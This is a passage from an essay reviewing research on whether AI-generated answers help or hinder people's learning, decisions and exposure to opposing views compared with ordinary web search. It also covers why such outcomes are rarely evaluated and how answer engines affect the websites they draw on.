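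Other experiments suggest that evidence helps most when people can inspect it easily. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data analysis chatbot whose citations open a small window showing the steps behind a claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations made people rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. For incorrect claims, they also worked better than showing the program code, probably because the steps were easier to follow.

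In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers about a document. When given a language model's explanation, they accepted more answers and missed more errors than with the document alone. Passages retrieved from the document led them to accept fewer answers, but they also tended to reject correct ones.

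## What people learn and decide with answers instead of search results

People who read an AI answer, even a well-cited one, could learn less or make worse decisions than if they had spent an hour going through a list of links. Researchers debated this before today's answer engines existed, and some have since tested it in experiments.

### The case for an expert's answer

In *Rethinking Search* (2021), Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google argued for giving people answers instead of search results. People with a question would like to ask an expert, they wrote, but often end up at a search engine, which leaves them to choose among pages and assemble the answer themselves. The researchers did not object to lists of links for people who want to reach a particular website or buy something.

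Metzler and colleagues gave the example of a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returned relevant pages with short extracts. A language model returned a fluent answer, but with no sign of where it came from or how complete it was. The researchers called such models dilettantes. They wanted a "domain expert", a system that would cite sources and write answers as good as a human expert's, whether or not it understood them.

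In their view, a good answer draws on authoritative sources and identifies them, avoids social bias, treats the sides of a dispute fairly and uses words the reader can understand. They admitted that even defining a measure of all this would be hard.

Metzler and colleagues also suggested abolishing the search index and storing the whole collection inside one model. Most answer engines have kept the index and search it before writing, but the answers they display are close to what Metzler and colleagues described.

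### The case for looking through results

In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) objected to both the technology and the goal. They argued that language models learn only which words tend to go together, so they have no access to meaning and should not be treated as experts. They considered it a category error to expect such a model to do arithmetic or reason about time. Current models do both well, which weakens this part of their argument. Their warning that conversational fluency makes people trust a system more than they should has held up better.

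Their objection to the goal doesn't depend on how good the models are. Following the information scientist Gary Marchionini, they distinguished looking up a fact from learning about a subject or investigating it. A direct answer suits a lookup, but people who are learning often don't know what to ask until they see what information is available.

Someone facing eviction might search for help and find pages from government offices, charities, religious groups and predatory companies. By looking through them, the person learns what kinds of help exist and can start to tell the sources apart, whereas a single written answer may leave out most of these options. Someone buying a mattress may likewise need to browse before they know what one should cost or which features matter to them.

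Another of their examples is a person looking for a 24-hour nurse line who doesn't know that the right number depends on their insurance. In the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), Bender says this happened to a friend, who waited a long time on hold for a nurse who couldn't help. A list of links would have shown there were different plans. But a conversational system can now ask which plan the person has, so this example is weaker than it was.

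Shah and Bender also called existing search engines clearly insufficient, because people who spread misinformation can work their way up the rankings and appear beside credible sources. They wanted tools that help people tell sources apart.

*Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024) argued that some "friction", a small amount of effort, is good for people because it lets them question what they find and change what they are looking for. The paper accepted the use of language models to sort documents and reword queries. It considered written answers less risky when their sources appear beside them, but called for user studies of how often people click through to check. Later studies of everyday searching found that people rarely click through.

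### The best replies

For people who find searching hardest, the effort it takes can be an obstacle. Shah and Bender's own 2024 review describes a study of 89 adults looking for health information. Among those with low health literacy, a third found a clinical trial that met the criteria when a conversational agent helped them, and none did with the ordinary search engine.

Someone who reads one written answer can also explore by asking for the other side of the argument or for more options. Combining many pages takes work that not everyone has time for. Marti Hearst, a search researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Communications of the ACM's *In Search of Better Search* that generative AI's great strength is summarizing huge amounts of information in fluent, organized text.

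The dispute is about whether sorting through search results benefits people, for example through better decisions or deeper knowledge, or only takes up their time.

### Speed and correct decisions

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and choose between pairs of cars. The better car had more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. The researchers randomly gave each person either a search tool based on Bing or a question-answering tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered from its training without searching the web.

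The fifth and last pair included a Toyota 4Runner because the model tended to get its cargo space wrong. The task specified cargo space with the rear seats down, but the model gave the figure with the seats up, which made the roomier car look smaller.

| | Bing search | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
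| Correct choices, last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the first four pairs of cars, people using the language model took half as long, with no detectable loss of accuracy. On the last pair, 27 of the 51 language model users got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car, while the other 24 got a right answer and chose the right one. Nobody asked again after a wrong answer. The language model users and the comparison group rated their tools as equally reliable.

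Whether the tool is worth using depends on how often such errors occur and how harmful they are. Suppose one choice in twenty is like the last pair. The tool then adds about 0.023 wrong choices per decision (0.05 × 0.46) and saves 1.8 minutes. It is worth using if a wrong choice is less harmful than losing about 78 minutes (1.8 / 0.023). That is true of most questions asked out of idle curiosity, but not of buying a delivery vehicle.

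In a second experiment, 120 people used GPT-3, and some of them saw red highlighting on numbers to which the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult pair, 26% chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting alone, and 58% when the more probable numbers were also highlighted in green. Most of the gain came from people who asked again after seeing a number in red.

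The design favored this result. The researchers had given the model the true measurements for everything except the first query about the last pair, so a second query was likely to return the right answer. The colors were also a good guide to the errors, whereas the confidence signs in some of the trust experiments were unrelated to whether an answer was correct.

These error rates are weak evidence about current engines, which search the web and would probably find the right cargo space. People probably still rely on the answers, though, since in the 2026 experiment on hard medical questions they did about as well as guessing when the AI was wrong, even with links and a search panel on the same screen. Current engines make fewer mistakes, so relying on them misleads people less often, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice.

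### Depth of learning

Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with more than 10,000 people. In most of them, participants learned about a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, either by following links from a Google search or by asking a language model like ChatGPT. They could take as long as they liked, then wrote advice to a friend.

Melumad reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that people who had used a language model felt they had learned less and put less effort into their advice. Their advice was also shorter, more generic and less factual. Another 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing which tool the writers had used. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), these raters found the language-model group's advice less helpful,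 less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Melumad and Yun ran an experiment in which both groups saw the same facts, to test whether Google had simply shown people more varied information. The difference remained. It also remained when everyone used Google but some people learned from AI Overviews and others from ordinary results. When a chatbot added web links to its answers, people had little motivation to open them after reading the summary, and they still ended up with shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary Google.

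This is the best evidence for Shah and Bender's objection to the goal. The experiment with identical facts suggests that a summary can teach less even when it contains the same facts as the pages. Better models therefore won't necessarily remove the gap, and the finding should apply to current systems better than the 2023 error rates do.

The experiments tested knowledge indirectly, by having participants write advice once, soon after reading. This doesn't show what people remember a month later or whether their vegetables grow. Participants also decided when to stop, so the results don't show that someone who spent equal time with a language model would learn less. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People who need the knowledge might question a chatbot more thoroughly,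 although the effect persisted in later experiments on topics that mattered personally to participants.

Melumad recommends language models for quick factual questions but warns against relying on their summaries alone for deep knowledge of a subject. Shah and Bender drew much the same distinction between lookup and learning.

### Evidence that chatbots help people learn

Studies of teaching have found more favorable results. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025. In all four, language model use was associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, and moderate gains in reasoning and independence.

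*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* covers only randomized trials. In 12 trials with 955 students, language models used as personal learning aids raised knowledge scores by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But results varied so much that a new trial's result could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.81 and 1.88 standard deviations, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

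These findings are compatible with Melumad and Yun's. Students who use a chatbot and outperform a control group would not necessarily outperform students who use a search engine. A learning aid can also ask questions, set exercises and correct mistakes, so the student still has work to do, whereas an answer engine's summary leaves the student little to do.

Direct comparisons with search are fewer and smaller. In *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet*, medical students did a counseling task with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Google, printed material or a video. The ChatGPT and Google groups gave more detailed answers than the other two. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier experiment in which people doing online research with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those using a search engine, who appeared to engage with the subject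 in more depth. It also describes undergraduates who felt more engaged when they studied with ChatGPT but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional methods, so a questionnaire about the experience would have been misleading, as with trust.

### Opposing views

Shah and Bender also feared that written answers would narrow what people see. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao ran two experiments on this. People asked more one-sided questions with a conversational system built on a language model than with conventional search. A system that shared their opinions made the bias worse.

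A newer model might give a more balanced reply to the same one-sided question, but the bias started with what people asked. Chat may encourage it because people write whole sentences, which leave more room for opinion than a few keywords.

Evidence from web browsing points in a different direction. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied people's everyday browsing and found signs that language model use is associated with more individual exploration. People who choose to use language models may already be more curious, and visiting a wider range of websites is different from reading people one disagrees with. Still, a laboratory task on a single disputed topic can't show what people do with the time an answer engine saves them.

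### Why few evaluations measure these outcomes

A test collection takes a lot of work to build but little to use. Alaofi and colleagues explain that most attempts to extend it, for example to whole search sessions, took more work to build or run and never became standard. Experiments on learning and decisions take more work each time they are run, because a participant who has already compared two cars can't do it again as a beginner, so each new version of a system needs new people.

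It also needs a lot of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p and q, at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

independent decisions. For the 92% and 95% in the car experiment, that is about 1,050 per group. Spatharioti and colleagues had 90 people who made four such choices each, and choices by the same person aren't independent. The study was large enough to expose the failure on the last pair, but too small to show whether GPT-3.5 was slightly better or slightly worse on the others.

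The systems also change faster than researchers can publish. Spatharioti and colleagues ran their first experiment in spring 2023, and the paper appeared at a conference two years later.

Search without AI answers is becoming hard to find as a comparison condition, because ordinary search engines now write answers too. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* compares ChatGPT running GPT-5.3 with conventional web search, and tests whether students can apply what they learned to a similar problem. The researchers worked in mainland China, where the version of Bing they used had no generated answers, and checked screen recordings to confirm that none had appeared. Students in the ChatGPT-only group could not open outside web pages. These controls make the comparison clean, but at home most people can switch between ChatGPT and web search.

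The largest field experiments avoid some of these difficulties but measure other outcomes. For example, the 2026 study that hid AI Overviews from some people for two weeks recorded clicks and satisfaction, but not whether people learned more or made better decisions. Researchers currently have far more data on what answers contain than on how people use them. Allan and colleagues want evaluation to cover the entire search process.

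### The people who write the sources

Answer engines need web pages to draw on, and many people who write them depend on visitors. Gholami and colleagues describe the arrangement that supports much of the web, in which search engines send people to other sites and earn money from advertising. About 60% of Google searches now end without a click to an outside website, and that share grew as generative AI spread.

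The 60% figure is weak evidence of harm, because other things changed in the same years and many searches, such as those about the weather, never needed a click. Much stronger evidence comes from the randomized click experiment, in which AI Overviews cut visits to outside sites by more than a third.

How many clicks a site loses depends on how often the searches that lead to it produce an overview. If 18% of them do, the rate in Pew's study, the experiment's click rates imply a loss of about 4 clicks out of 65 per hundred searches, or 6%. If 65% do, the rate for queries that began with a question word in the audit of trending searches, the loss is about 15 clicks out of 63, or 24%. A site that people look for by name may lose almost nothing, while one that explains why leaves change color could lose a quarter of its search visitors.

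The browsing study by Gholami and colleagues associates language models with a shift in attention across the web, so some sites may gain, though not necessarily the ones that answers draw on.

How much less people will write is also uncertain. Government agencies and universities publish health advice whether or not it earns money. Commercial health sites are more at risk, and in the audit of health questions, they appeared more often among the sources AI Overviews cited than among the top ordinary results. If such sites closed, the overviews would lose some of the sources they use most. A test collection can't measure this damage because its documents are fixed, so an answer engine that drove its sources out of business would keep the same score.

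Shah and Bender worry about the quality of the web as well as its size. Their 2024 article cites Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which found that people were passing on chatbot answers that looked good but that they hadn't reliably tested.

Writers may also change their pages because of how a search engine presents them. In October 2021, Google summarized a University of Utah list of things not to do after a seizure but left out the words "Do not", which turned the warnings into instructions. The university apparently responded by replacing the list with a link to a short video, so people who went straight to its page lost the list as well.
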